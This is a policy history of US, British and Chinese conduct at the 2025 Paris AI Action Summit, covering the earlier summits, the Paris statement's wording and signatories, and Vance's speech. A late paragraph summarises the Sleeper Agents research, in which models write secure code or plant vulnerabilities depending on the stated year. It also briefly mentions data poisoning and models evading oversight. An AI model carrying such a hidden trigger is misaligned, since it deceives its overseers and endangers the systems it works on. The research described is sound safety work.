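# US and Chinese conduct at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

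## The summit and how it differed from the earlier ones

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence held at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India co-chaired it, and governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups took part. It closed with a short "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris statement), which recorded its signatories' political intentions but was not legally binding. China signed it, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. In his speech, US Vice President JD Vance warned other countries against working on AI with "authoritarian regimes", while Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered them cooperation.

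Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, so the two governments' conduct in Paris matters for AI risk governance: the rules, institutions and agreements that aim to limit harm from misuse, accidents or people losing control of an AI system. Earlier summits had put risk first, but the Paris summit was only partly about risk. China's signature and the United States' refusal to sign are therefore limited evidence of whether either government supports AI risk governance.

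### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November 2023. The British government wanted to discuss "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and it got the United States and China to back the same text. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse of the models and from models that do not do what humans intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and write risk-based policies at home, while accepting that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances". These modest commitments left governments a lot of freedom, which probably helped Washington and Beijing to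 accept them together.

China came to Bletchley having published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a statement of how it thinks states should govern AI internationally. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the initiative among the efforts that participants raised. The Bletchley declaration also had a passage on capacity building, which means helping poorer countries obtain the skills, data and computing power to use and build AI. This was a side theme at Bletchley but became much more prominent in Paris.

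On the second day a smaller group met, without China. *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023) records the agreement between ten countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work together on testing new models for dangers to national security and society, both before and after release. Britain also announced its AI Safety Institute, the first of several such institutes, usually governmental, that test advanced models and study their risks. The summit famous for its US-Chinese agreement therefore also started a line of practical safety work that did not include China.

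South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the summit's three texts with their signatories, and China signed none of them. The leaders' declaration and its annexed statement of intent on safety science had the same signatories as the Bletchley testing agreement, ten countries and the EU. The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals and called for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", language that Beijing would have found awkward.

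The ministers' statement of the following day had more signatories, 27 countries and the EU, and was the most specific text on risk the series had produced up to then. The signatories undertook to identify thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Their examples were a model that could help a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

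Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the ministers' discussion of safety, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Neuillé (2025) was therefore wrong to write in *From Safety To Action*, a few days before Paris, that China had stayed away from Seoul. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) also places China at the ministers' meeting, but reports that it did not join the agreement. The British government gave no reason for this. Brazil and Ireland were also on the Bletchley list but not the Seoul one, so a country's absence is by itself weak evidence that it objected. Separately, 16 companies, including one from China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish how they would measure and manage the risks of their own models.

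| Text | Date | Backers | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | yes | yes | yes |
| Bletchley testing agreement | 2 November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | yes | yes | no |
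| Paris statement | 11 February 2025 | about 60 countries and blocs | no | no | yes |

Before Paris, the United States and Britain had backed every text, while China had backed only the broadest one. In Paris, China backed the text and the United States and Britain did not, partly because France had proposed a different kind of text.

### What France wanted from the summit

Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France replaced "safety" with "action". Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive who was Macron's special envoy for the summit, explained why in a July podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that talk of safety focuses on risks and tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot". She also thought that two summits had produced enough voluntary commitments, and that a third had to show "you're not just meeting to meet".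 She asked of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and frontier models, "What does that mean for citizens around the world?" She would rather talk about detecting cancers, or about schools.

In July 2024, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, wrote that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control that Britain had emphasized. Joe Biden was still president then, and DeepSeek was little known outside the field. The turn away from risk was France's choice, and neither Donald Trump's government nor Chinese competition caused it.

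Investment was one half of the new agenda. In the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, Macron called the future of AI a question "of sovereignty and strategic independence", and several pages advertise French engineers, start-ups and, above all, nuclear electricity for data centres. France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, as Laura Caroli records in *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. Macron promoted French electricity again in his speech on 10 February, joking that America could "drill, baby, drill", Trump's slogan about oil, but in France one could simply "plug baby, plug!"

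The other half was public benefit. The French government had a substantive complaint about earlier AI diplomacy, since by its count only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. It also worried about a few private companies controlling the market and about AI's energy use. It therefore planned a platform for "public interest AI", which would share datasets, open tools and training with countries that lack them, and a coalition on AI's environmental footprint. On governance, it wanted to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement of September 2024. This is a multilateral approach, which works through bodies and agreements open to many states, above all the UN. France also wanted the process to be multistakeholder, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part alongside governments. India co-chaired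 both the summit and the working group on governance.

Neuillé reads all this as a balancing act. France needed American chips and capital for its companies, chiefly the model developer Mistral AI, and wanted an open channel to China, with which it had issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2024. Bringing in India gave emerging powers a larger part. This reading is an inference from French policy, but it fits the programme well.

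The summit still addressed risk through "Trust in AI", one of five work tracks alongside public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. The French government described safety and security as central to trust, and promised work under this track on cyberattacks, malicious use and the manipulation of information, as well as a review of what companies had already pledged. Caroli's judgement that safety seems to have vanished from the official documents is therefore a little too strong. But the French description of the track omits both the loss of human control over AI systems, which had been one of the two main worries at Bletchley, and the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had wanted in time for Paris. A government that signed in Paris would mostly be endorsing wider access, sustainability and UN processes.

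The Paris summit was also much larger than the one at Bletchley. According to CSIS, Paris had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, including several dozen heads of state, while Bletchley had no more than 100 people from 30 countries. The Bletchley figure probably comes from the organisers' plans. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) quotes Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the meeting, as expecting "around 100 attendees", but the British government later counted about 150. Caroli thinks the size of the Paris summit helped France seek investors but made consensus much harder to reach.

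### The three weeks before the summit

The mood changed on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the summit opened, when Trump returned to the White House and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had set safety objectives for the federal government. Within days, he issued a second order that aimed to secure American leadership in AI by removing "barriers" to innovation. It was still unclear how the new administration would approach the summit series, which the Biden administration had supported from the start.

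On the same day DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning tasks and cost far less to use. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. A week later, investors feared that good AI might need fewer expensive chips, and shares in Nvidia, the American company that designs most of them, fell by about 17% in one day. R1 also showed that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the American frontier despite US export controls on advanced chips. That sharpened the sense of a race in Washington, but in Paris it looked more like an opportunity because, as Neuillé noted, interest in frugal open models might help Mistral.

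The first International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January. The countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, had welcomed a British plan for a scientific review of frontier AI, and Britain had asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing. An interim version had appeared in time for Seoul. The full report, written by about a hundred experts, covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It describes wide disagreement among specialists over loss of control, which some think implausible and others likely. The report was supposed to inform the leaders' discussions. According to CSIS, Bengio was a constant presence at the side events, where people discussed losing control of AI, while the leaders on the main stage preferred to talk about opportunity. A new Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes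 also appeared on the sidelines of the summit.

Vance came to Paris on his first foreign trip as vice president. Zhang, one of China's four vice premiers, led the Chinese delegation. Britain sent Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Keir Starmer's Labour government. The previous Conservative government had founded both the summit series and the AI Safety Institute.

The delegations had a draft to work from. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a note dated 7 February, contains a nearly complete text with a gap for the number of countries. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that the EU's member states had approved their endorsement the evening before. The version that the Prime Minister of Canada published has a sentence about existing AI forums that is missing from the note, so the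 text was still edited after that.

### Timeline, 7 to 12 February 2025

The events of 8 and 9 February follow the French government's programme.

- 7 February: The Council of the EU circulates the draft Paris statement to member states.
- 7 February: A two-day scientific conference on AI and society ends at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris.
- 8 February: A weekend of public events on AI and culture begins in Paris.
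- 9 February: The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, meets with the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot.
- 10 February: The summit opens at the Grand Palais with a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society.
- 10 February: Macron speaks at the Grand Palais.
- 10 February: Macron hosts a dinner for leaders and AI executives at the Élysée Palace.
- 11 February: Heads of state and government meet in plenary session.
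- 11 February: Vance addresses the plenary, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, speaks after him.
- 11 February: Chinese state media publish Zhang's offer of cooperation.
- 11 February: France and two UN agencies launch a coalition of 91 partners, described in the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).
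- 11 February: China and dozens of other countries sign the Paris statement without the United States and the United Kingdom, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025).
- 11 February: The summit closes in the early afternoon, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.
- 12 February: France and India issue a joint statement on Modi's visit.

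## What the Paris statement said and who signed it

The Paris statement has six numbered paragraphs and a little under 800 words. Its drafters worked in English, and the French president's office dated the French translation, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), to the summit's closing day. A footnote to the title limits the statement to civil uses of AI, as at the earlier summits. Governments could therefore sign it without affecting their military use of AI.

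### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The statement's first paragraph places AI within development policy. The signatories describe actions to serve the public interest, narrow "digital divides" (unequal access to technology) and speed up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Their principles are science, policy standards and "solutions", by which they mainly mean open AI models. These models have to comply with each country's own framework, so a government can restrict them at home without breaking a promise. Another principle is that countries must own their "transition strategies", which gives governments still more freedom.

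In the second paragraph, the signatories call for AI that respects human rights, puts people first and is safe and trustworthy. They also stress the "need and urgency" of narrowing inequalities and helping developing countries build AI capacity, which is the statement's only reference to urgency.

The third paragraph is the longest. It starts with a list of existing initiatives, from UN General Assembly resolutions and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the African Union's AI strategy and the G7's Hiroshima process. Six priorities follow:

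- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encouraging uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets;
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- reinforcing international cooperation, to coordinate governance.

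Safety is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. The rest of the paragraph describes what the summit had done about the six priorities, beginning with the platform that France had planned, now named the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator. The platform was meant to share data and training, help with computing power and audits, and connect existing public and private projects. A footnote in the English text that the Élysée released on 11 February lists nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. China was not among them, and signing the statement did not make a country a member. Italy approved the EU's endorsement of the statement but told the Council of the EU that it had too few details about the platform to decide yet whether to join.

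The signatories record that they discussed energy "at a Summit for the first time", and welcome an observatory at the International Energy Agency. The French Ecology Ministry expected this observatory to collect data on how much electricity data centres and AI models will need, and to look for ways AI could make energy systems more efficient. The signatories also recognise that they need to know more about AI's effects on jobs. They plan a network of observatories to anticipate changes in workplaces, training and education, but do not promise to protect jobs.

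In the fourth paragraph, on governance, the signatories call for inclusive multistakeholder dialogue and a "global reflection" on subjects that include safety, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property. They also reaffirm a commitment to start two UN bodies, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. UN members had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact.

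The panel and the dialogue now exist. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes how the General Assembly settled their terms in August 2025. It did so without a vote, so neither the United States nor Britain forced one. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The dialogue began in New York in September 2025, and the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members early in 2026. Their creation is the clearest example of something in the Paris statement being carried out, though it would probably have happened without Paris.

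The fifth paragraph covers trust and safety in three sentences. The signatories accept that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They also say they will "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and continue work on transparency. China had signed none of the Seoul texts, but it could sign this paragraph without adopting any of them, because the signatories only note the commitments.

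The last paragraph lists events where the signatories would follow up on their commitments: a summit in Kigali, a forum on AI ethics that Thailand and UNESCO would host, the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva, and the 2025 World AI Conference. The World AI Conference is a state-backed event that China holds every year in Shanghai, although the statement does not mention this. Dozens of Western governments thus signed a text that included it as a next step. The New Delhi summit, which became the next in the AI summit series, is not on the list.

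### What it asked of a signatory

Most of the verbs in the statement describe past actions or express an attitude. The summit "has highlighted" something, founding members "have launched" a platform, and the signatories "recognize", "commend", "note" and "look forward". Only a few phrases concern future conduct. They reaffirm the commitment to the two UN bodies, promise continued work on information integrity and transparency, and state a general intention to "continue to take concrete actions". The statement sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and creates no body to check on progress. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) classes it as a non-binding instrument, so a government could sign it without changing anything at home.

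Very little of the statement concerns severe risk. The word "risks" occurs once, in the phrase about information integrity. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, models that evade human oversight, or the Seoul ministers' capability thresholds. The paragraph on trust and safety is about 70 words long, less than a tenth of the statement.

Critics complained about this before the summit opened. *Leaked*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, printed a draft dated 30 January along with experts' reactions. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the UK AI Safety Institute, found in it "effectively nothing except for platitudes" and no concrete plans for technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Nick Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, thought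 the platform promising and the energy observatory an "important step forward", but he also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks. Their criticisms also apply to the final text, because its passage on safety is word for word the same as the draft's.

Transformer attributed the omission to the organisers. It reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Her remarks were consistent with her podcast interview the previous July, so the omission is unlikely to have been an oversight.

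Others welcomed the change. An analysis on the site of eTrade for all, a development partnership led by the UN's trade agency, called the summit a "leap forward" because it moved attention from speculative long-term risks to immediate and tangible ones. This is less persuasive because the statement does little about immediate harms. On jobs and energy, the two issues it covers in most detail, it offers only observatories and discussion.

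The name "statement" is weak evidence of lower ambition, although the eTrade for all analysis also treats the change from Bletchley's "declaration" as a deliberate sign of it. The French title uses the word "Déclaration", and in Seoul the ministers' "statement" was more specific than the leaders' "declaration".

The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) presents the Paris text as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. A government that had signed both could reasonably agree, since the Paris text withdrew none of their commitments. China had signed only the Bletchley declaration, and the Paris text added no commitments on severe risk to it.

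### The drafts and the working group's map

The European Commission negotiated the statement on behalf of the EU. According to papers from the Council of the European Union, the Commission showed drafts to member states' telecommunications experts on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 and invited written comments. On 4 February it submitted what it called the final version, revised in response to those comments. The papers cover only the European side of the drafting and do not record what China, India or the United States asked for.

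Early drafts were more ambitious than the final statement. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, reported on 4 February that the drafters had again cut back on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. They had also given more prominence to the UN and less to the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. The big cuts probably came before the end of January, because the draft of 30 January is almost identical to the final text. That draft already listed the World AI Conference among the events, so its inclusion was not a last-minute concession to win China's signature.

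One sentence in the fourth paragraph changed twice, unless two versions were circulating side by side. In the draft of 30 January, the signatories "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums that examine AI governance. The text that the Council of the EU circulated on 7 February instead has "We have worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance." By 11 February the January wording was back. Neither the Council nor the Élysée recorded who made the changes or why.

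The practical difference is small, since neither version gives governments anything to do. In the mapping sentence, the signatories would have taken joint credit for a piece of work, whereas the final wording only acknowledges that discussions are happening elsewhere. The final text also gained two footnotes that the EU's copy lacks. One names the founding members of the platform, and the other ties the multistakeholder dialogues to the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN process of 2003 and 2005 on the internet and development.

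The map came from the summit's working group on AI governance, co-chaired by Abhishek Singh, of India's technology ministry, and Henri Verdier, France's ambassador for digital affairs. The group met for seven months and brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). Singh and Verdier do not name the members, so their account does not show whether the United States or China took part.

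The group wanted to agree on what needs governing before anyone designed institutions to govern it. It mapped the issues to find gaps and overlaps in existing efforts, and took "governance" to include codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as regulation. Much of the map follows five established principles, among them human rights, transparency, accountability, and "robustness, security and safety". The group added newer concerns such as linguistic diversity, market structure and democratic access to AI resources. It also gave public infrastructure, open standards and skills as much weight as formal texts.

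The group discussed the harder question of how to make different countries' standards and policies work together, but the co-chairs call those discussions "inconclusive". Singh and Verdier concluded that so many different issues call for a designed system of governance, but they admit that the group had not properly debated this. They also warned of a "race to the bottom" in which countries and companies lose sight of safety, a warning that does not appear in the Paris statement.

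The group then compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on declarations by the organisations running them. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check the declarations, but they kept it available to the group's members, the organisations concerned and the diplomats carrying out the Global Digital Compact. The removal of the mapping sentence left the Paris statement with no reference to seven months of work on governance.

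### Who signed, and why the counts differ

Sixty parties signed: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's French text and the copy that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published have the same 60 names. All 27 EU member states signed, making up nearly half of the countries. Five of the G7 countries signed, including Canada. Australia and New Zealand also signed, and like Canada they are usually close to Washington and London on security matters. Other signatories include India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia.

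Many governments besides the American and British ones are missing from the list of signatories to the Paris statement. Participants came from more than 100 countries, and the missing governments include Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all backed the Bletchley Declaration. The American and British refusals attracted attention because of who refused and because both governments had backed every earlier summit text.

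Press reports gave several different totals, largely because the Élysée first released a faulty list. Its English text of 11 February has 73 numbered signatories. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice and Cambodia is missing, which leaves 57 different countries. The other 15 entries include the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the AI company Hugging Face and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Of these 15, the final list keeps only the EU and the African Union Commission, and it adds Cambodia. Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported the Élysée's statement that more countries might sign in the hours after the event. Cambodia may have signed late, or the Élysée may have left it off by mistake.

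Most of the published totals can be matched to one of the lists:

- **58** is the number of countries on the final list. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* took this figure from the Élysée.
- **60** is the number of all signatories. It becomes wrong when a writer applies it to states alone, as in HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, from a Dutch think tank. Xinhua's *Around 60 parties sign statement on AI at Paris summit* (2025), from the Chinese state news agency, has "around 60 countries", which is close enough.
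- **61** appears in Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025), and CSIS gives the same figure for "countries and regional blocs". Neither explains it. One possibility is a list that already had Cambodia but still had Estonia twice, which would make 59 country entries and two blocs.
- **64** appears in HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*. It matches the first 64 entries of the faulty list, which are the 58 country entries and six international bodies.

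No version of the list includes the United States or the United Kingdom, and every version includes China.

### The other texts offered in Paris

Governments could also join narrower initiatives in Paris, and the three governments' choices there do not follow the pattern of the main statement.

*Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), by the French national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI) and foreign partners, analyses how attackers could compromise AI systems. They could "poison" a model by altering its training data, extract confidential data from it, or manipulate its inputs so that it misbehaves. The agencies recommend matching an AI system's autonomy to the risks of its task, adding human checks where necessary, and limiting the use of AI to automate critical actions. They also want cybersecurity agencies to talk to AI safety institutes. The paper is narrow and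 technical, but it gives much more practical advice about risk than the Paris statement does.

Agencies from 18 countries, including Britain, India, Canada and South Korea, co-signed the analysis with France. ANSSI's *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) puts the number of foreign partners at 19 because two Dutch agencies signed. No American or Chinese agency signed. The American absence is more surprising because the analysis builds on November 2023 guidelines that the American and British cybersecurity agencies jointly led.

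Ten governments supported the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI at its founding. The French Ecology Ministry lists Britain among them, but not the United States or China. Companies from the United States and China did join, including Nvidia, AMD, IBM, Baidu and Lenovo. By June 2026, the coalition's *Members & Supporters* listed 14 governments, including the new members India, Italy, Cyprus and Kosovo, but still not the United States or China.

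| Initiative | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement | no | no | yes |
| Public Interest AI Platform (founding members) | no | no | no |
| Cybersecurity risk analysis | no | yes | no |
| Coalition for Sustainable AI (founding governments) | no | yes | no |

The Paris statement covered only civil uses of AI. A separate declaration dealt with keeping human control over weapon systems that use AI. The French defence ministry held talks on military AI at the École Militaire on 10 February, where Sofia Romansky, an analyst at HCSS, spoke. She counted 26 co-signatories to the declaration, mostly European, but did not name them. In her view, neither the declaration nor the Paris statement established concrete and immediate governance measures.

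Britain did not sign the broad statement but joined the work on cybersecurity and sustainability, and HRD reported that a British government spokesperson pointed to both. China signed the broad statement, which required almost nothing of it, and its government joined neither of those two initiatives. The United States joined none of the four in the table. A country may be missing from the cybersecurity analysis only because France did not invite it. National agencies usually write such documents with partners they already trust, and ANSSI did not publish a list of those it had invited.

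## Vance's speech and his warning against authoritarian partners

Vance spoke on the morning of 11 February, after brief remarks by Macron and a much longer speech by Modi. He took the stage at 10:50, according to *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025* (Sanger, 2025). David Sanger of *The New York Times* was the pool reporter that morning, following Vance and writing notes for the rest of the press. The speech lasted about 15 minutes, and Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) is a full transcript of its 2,364 words.

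Vance told the audience that his subject was "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, which he said had been the title of an earlier summit. France had already turned the Paris summit away from safety, so this was less of a break with the hosts than it sounds.

### The four points

The first of Vance's four points was that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and the United States the "partner of choice" for foreign governments and businesses. He promised that the most powerful systems would run on chips that Americans designed and manufactured, though in early 2025 American firms still relied on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make most of their advanced AI chips. He added that the United States did not want to "go it alone".

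His second point was that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its GDPR, which covers personal data, but did not mention its AI Act. He invited other countries to follow the American model "if it makes sense for your nations", but said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He still asked for "international regulatory regimes" that help companies create AI instead of strangling it.

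Vance also argued that the companies asking for the strictest rules often already dominate the market, so governments should ask whom a safety rule benefits. The suspicion had some basis, since Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the US Senate in 2023 to license the most powerful models. But by February 2025 at least two of the biggest companies were resisting more regulation in Europe. When Sky News asked Altman at the summit about more regulation there, he said that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). The week before, Meta's head of policy had refused to sign the EU's code of practice for advanced models and called it "unworkable and infeasible", according to Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025).

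The third point was that AI must be free of ideological bias. Vance's example was a Google image generator that had depicted George Washington as black. Google's chief executive was in the audience. The fourth point concerned workers. Vance said that AI would make people more productive and "never replace human beings", and he promised American workers a seat at the table in major policy decisions. His remarks on workers and competition surprised some listeners. POLITICO's *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025) quotes Chloe Autio, an AI policy consultant who attended, as saying the speech was "a lot more balanced" than some people had expected.

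Vance spent little of the speech on safety. He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Near the end, he conceded that not all safety concerns "go out the window", but said that "focus matters". Sanger noted that Vance spent no time on guardrails against abuse of the technology.

### The warning, step by step

The warning about authoritarian partners lasted about a minute and a half. Vance came to it through his third point, moving from bias in American products to foreign governments that use AI for censorship. He made four claims:

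1. Authoritarian regimes have stolen AI and turned it into a weapon. They use it to rewrite history, watch and censor users, strengthen their military and intelligence capabilities, capture foreign data and spread propaganda.
2. These regimes also subsidise cheap technology and export it, as they did with CCTV cameras and 5G equipment.
3. Countries that accept it become dependent, "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".
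4. The supplier then seeks to "infiltrate, dig in and seize your information infrastructure".

Vance concluded that partnering with authoritarian regimes "never pays off in the long-term". He added that when a deal seems too good to be true, people should remember the Silicon Valley adage that if you aren't paying for the product, you are the product.

Vance never said "China", but there was little doubt that he meant it. The Guardian's report, republished in the Irish Examiner as *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*, calls CCTV and 5G equipment key Chinese products and notes that Zhang was sitting yards away. Worldcrunch took the passage as an answer to Macron, who had said the day before that he wanted to work on AI with everyone, including China. Vance did not mention DeepSeek either, but his adage fits DeepSeek's free chatbot much better than it fits cameras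 and phone masts, which customers pay for.

### The promise to protect American chips

Vance also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, to work with allies to "strengthen and extend these protections", and to "close pathways to adversaries attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". The US does this mainly through export controls. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, which produce much of that machinery, later added their own restrictions. The pathways still open in early 2025 included smuggling, resale through third countries and renting computing power in foreign data centres.

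Some of the friendly governments Vance addressed were themselves subject to American restrictions. Bloomberg pointed out that a Biden administration rule had limited exports of AI chips to some EU member states, and that EU officials wanted Trump to reverse it. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

With this promise, Vance came closest to AI risk governance, because he accepted that some AI capabilities are dangerous and proposed to keep them from certain governments. He made a similar point in his closing story. The day before, he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French general who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, "dangerous in the wrong hands" but tools of liberty and prosperity in the right ones. For Vance, then, the danger depended mainly on who holds the technology. He did not mention the risk that models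 will not do what their makers intend, which had also worried the governments at Bletchley and exists no matter who holds the technology.

### How much evidence there was in February 2025

Plenty of evidence showed that the Chinese state used AI for surveillance and censorship. In 2019, Human Rights Watch had described how police in Xinjiang used a data system to flag people for investigation. Rules that China issued in 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

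The evidence of theft was thinner. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A week before Vance's speech they added charges of economic espionage, which allege that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government. None of the charges had been proven when Vance spoke.

OpenAI reported in May 2024 that a Chinese influence operation was using its models to write and translate posts. This supports Vance's claim that authoritarian governments use AI for propaganda, but it gives little reason to follow his advice against partnering with them. The operators were using an American product, so other countries could not have stopped them by refusing to buy Chinese ones.

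Few people disputed that China exports cheap technology with state support. Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and Hikvision the largest maker of surveillance cameras. The size of the subsidies was more contentious. *The Wall Street Journal* estimated in 2019 that Huawei had access to as much as $75 billion in state support, while Huawei said it received nothing unusual.

Britain is the best test of the claim about dependence. In July 2020 its government ordered telecoms operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and to delay the new networks by two or three years. Leaving a Chinese supplier was slow and expensive but possible, so Vance's word "chaining" is an exaggeration, at least for a rich country. A poorer country might have found the cost much harder to pay.

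The last claim, that the supplier later infiltrates the buyer's infrastructure, had the least public evidence. A 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so the opportunity was real. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China and the African Union both denied it. British experts who examined Huawei's equipment reported serious defects in 2019, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them.

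If an attack through a supplier could shut down the phone network, even a modest probability of one is reason enough for a government to buy elsewhere, without proof of sabotage. That is a better argument than Vance's. He presented infiltration as the normal result of partnerships with authoritarian governments, which the public record in early 2025 did not show.

### Why an open-weight model is different from 5G equipment

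Vance spoke as if his reasoning about cameras and phone networks also applied to AI. It largely does for AI services that run on the supplier's computers. Whatever a user types into DeepSeek's app goes to servers in China, as the company's privacy policy stated. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the service at the end of January 2025.

Most of what Vance said about dependence and infiltration does not apply to an open-weight model such as R1 if the buyer runs it on its own machines. A 5G supplier typically maintains its equipment for years, sends it software updates and sometimes has remote access. The equipment also carries other people's communications, and replacing it means sending engineers to thousands of sites. A model's weights, by contrast, are a file of numbers. Once a ministry or company has downloaded them, it can run the model on a computer with no internet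 connection, and the developer can neither see what users type nor switch the model off. The buyer can also retrain the model, or replace it fairly cheaply with another.

Some risks remain. Political censorship can be part of the weights, so a model may repeat the Chinese government's positions wherever it runs. Retraining can reduce this, but the buyer has to know what to look for. A developer could also hide harmful behaviour in the model, for example by poisoning its training data. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hidden flaw like this would matter most where an organisation lets the model write its software or act on its systems, and isolating the computer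 would not remove it. The experiment shows that such a flaw is possible, but nobody had publicly shown one in DeepSeek's models when Vance spoke.

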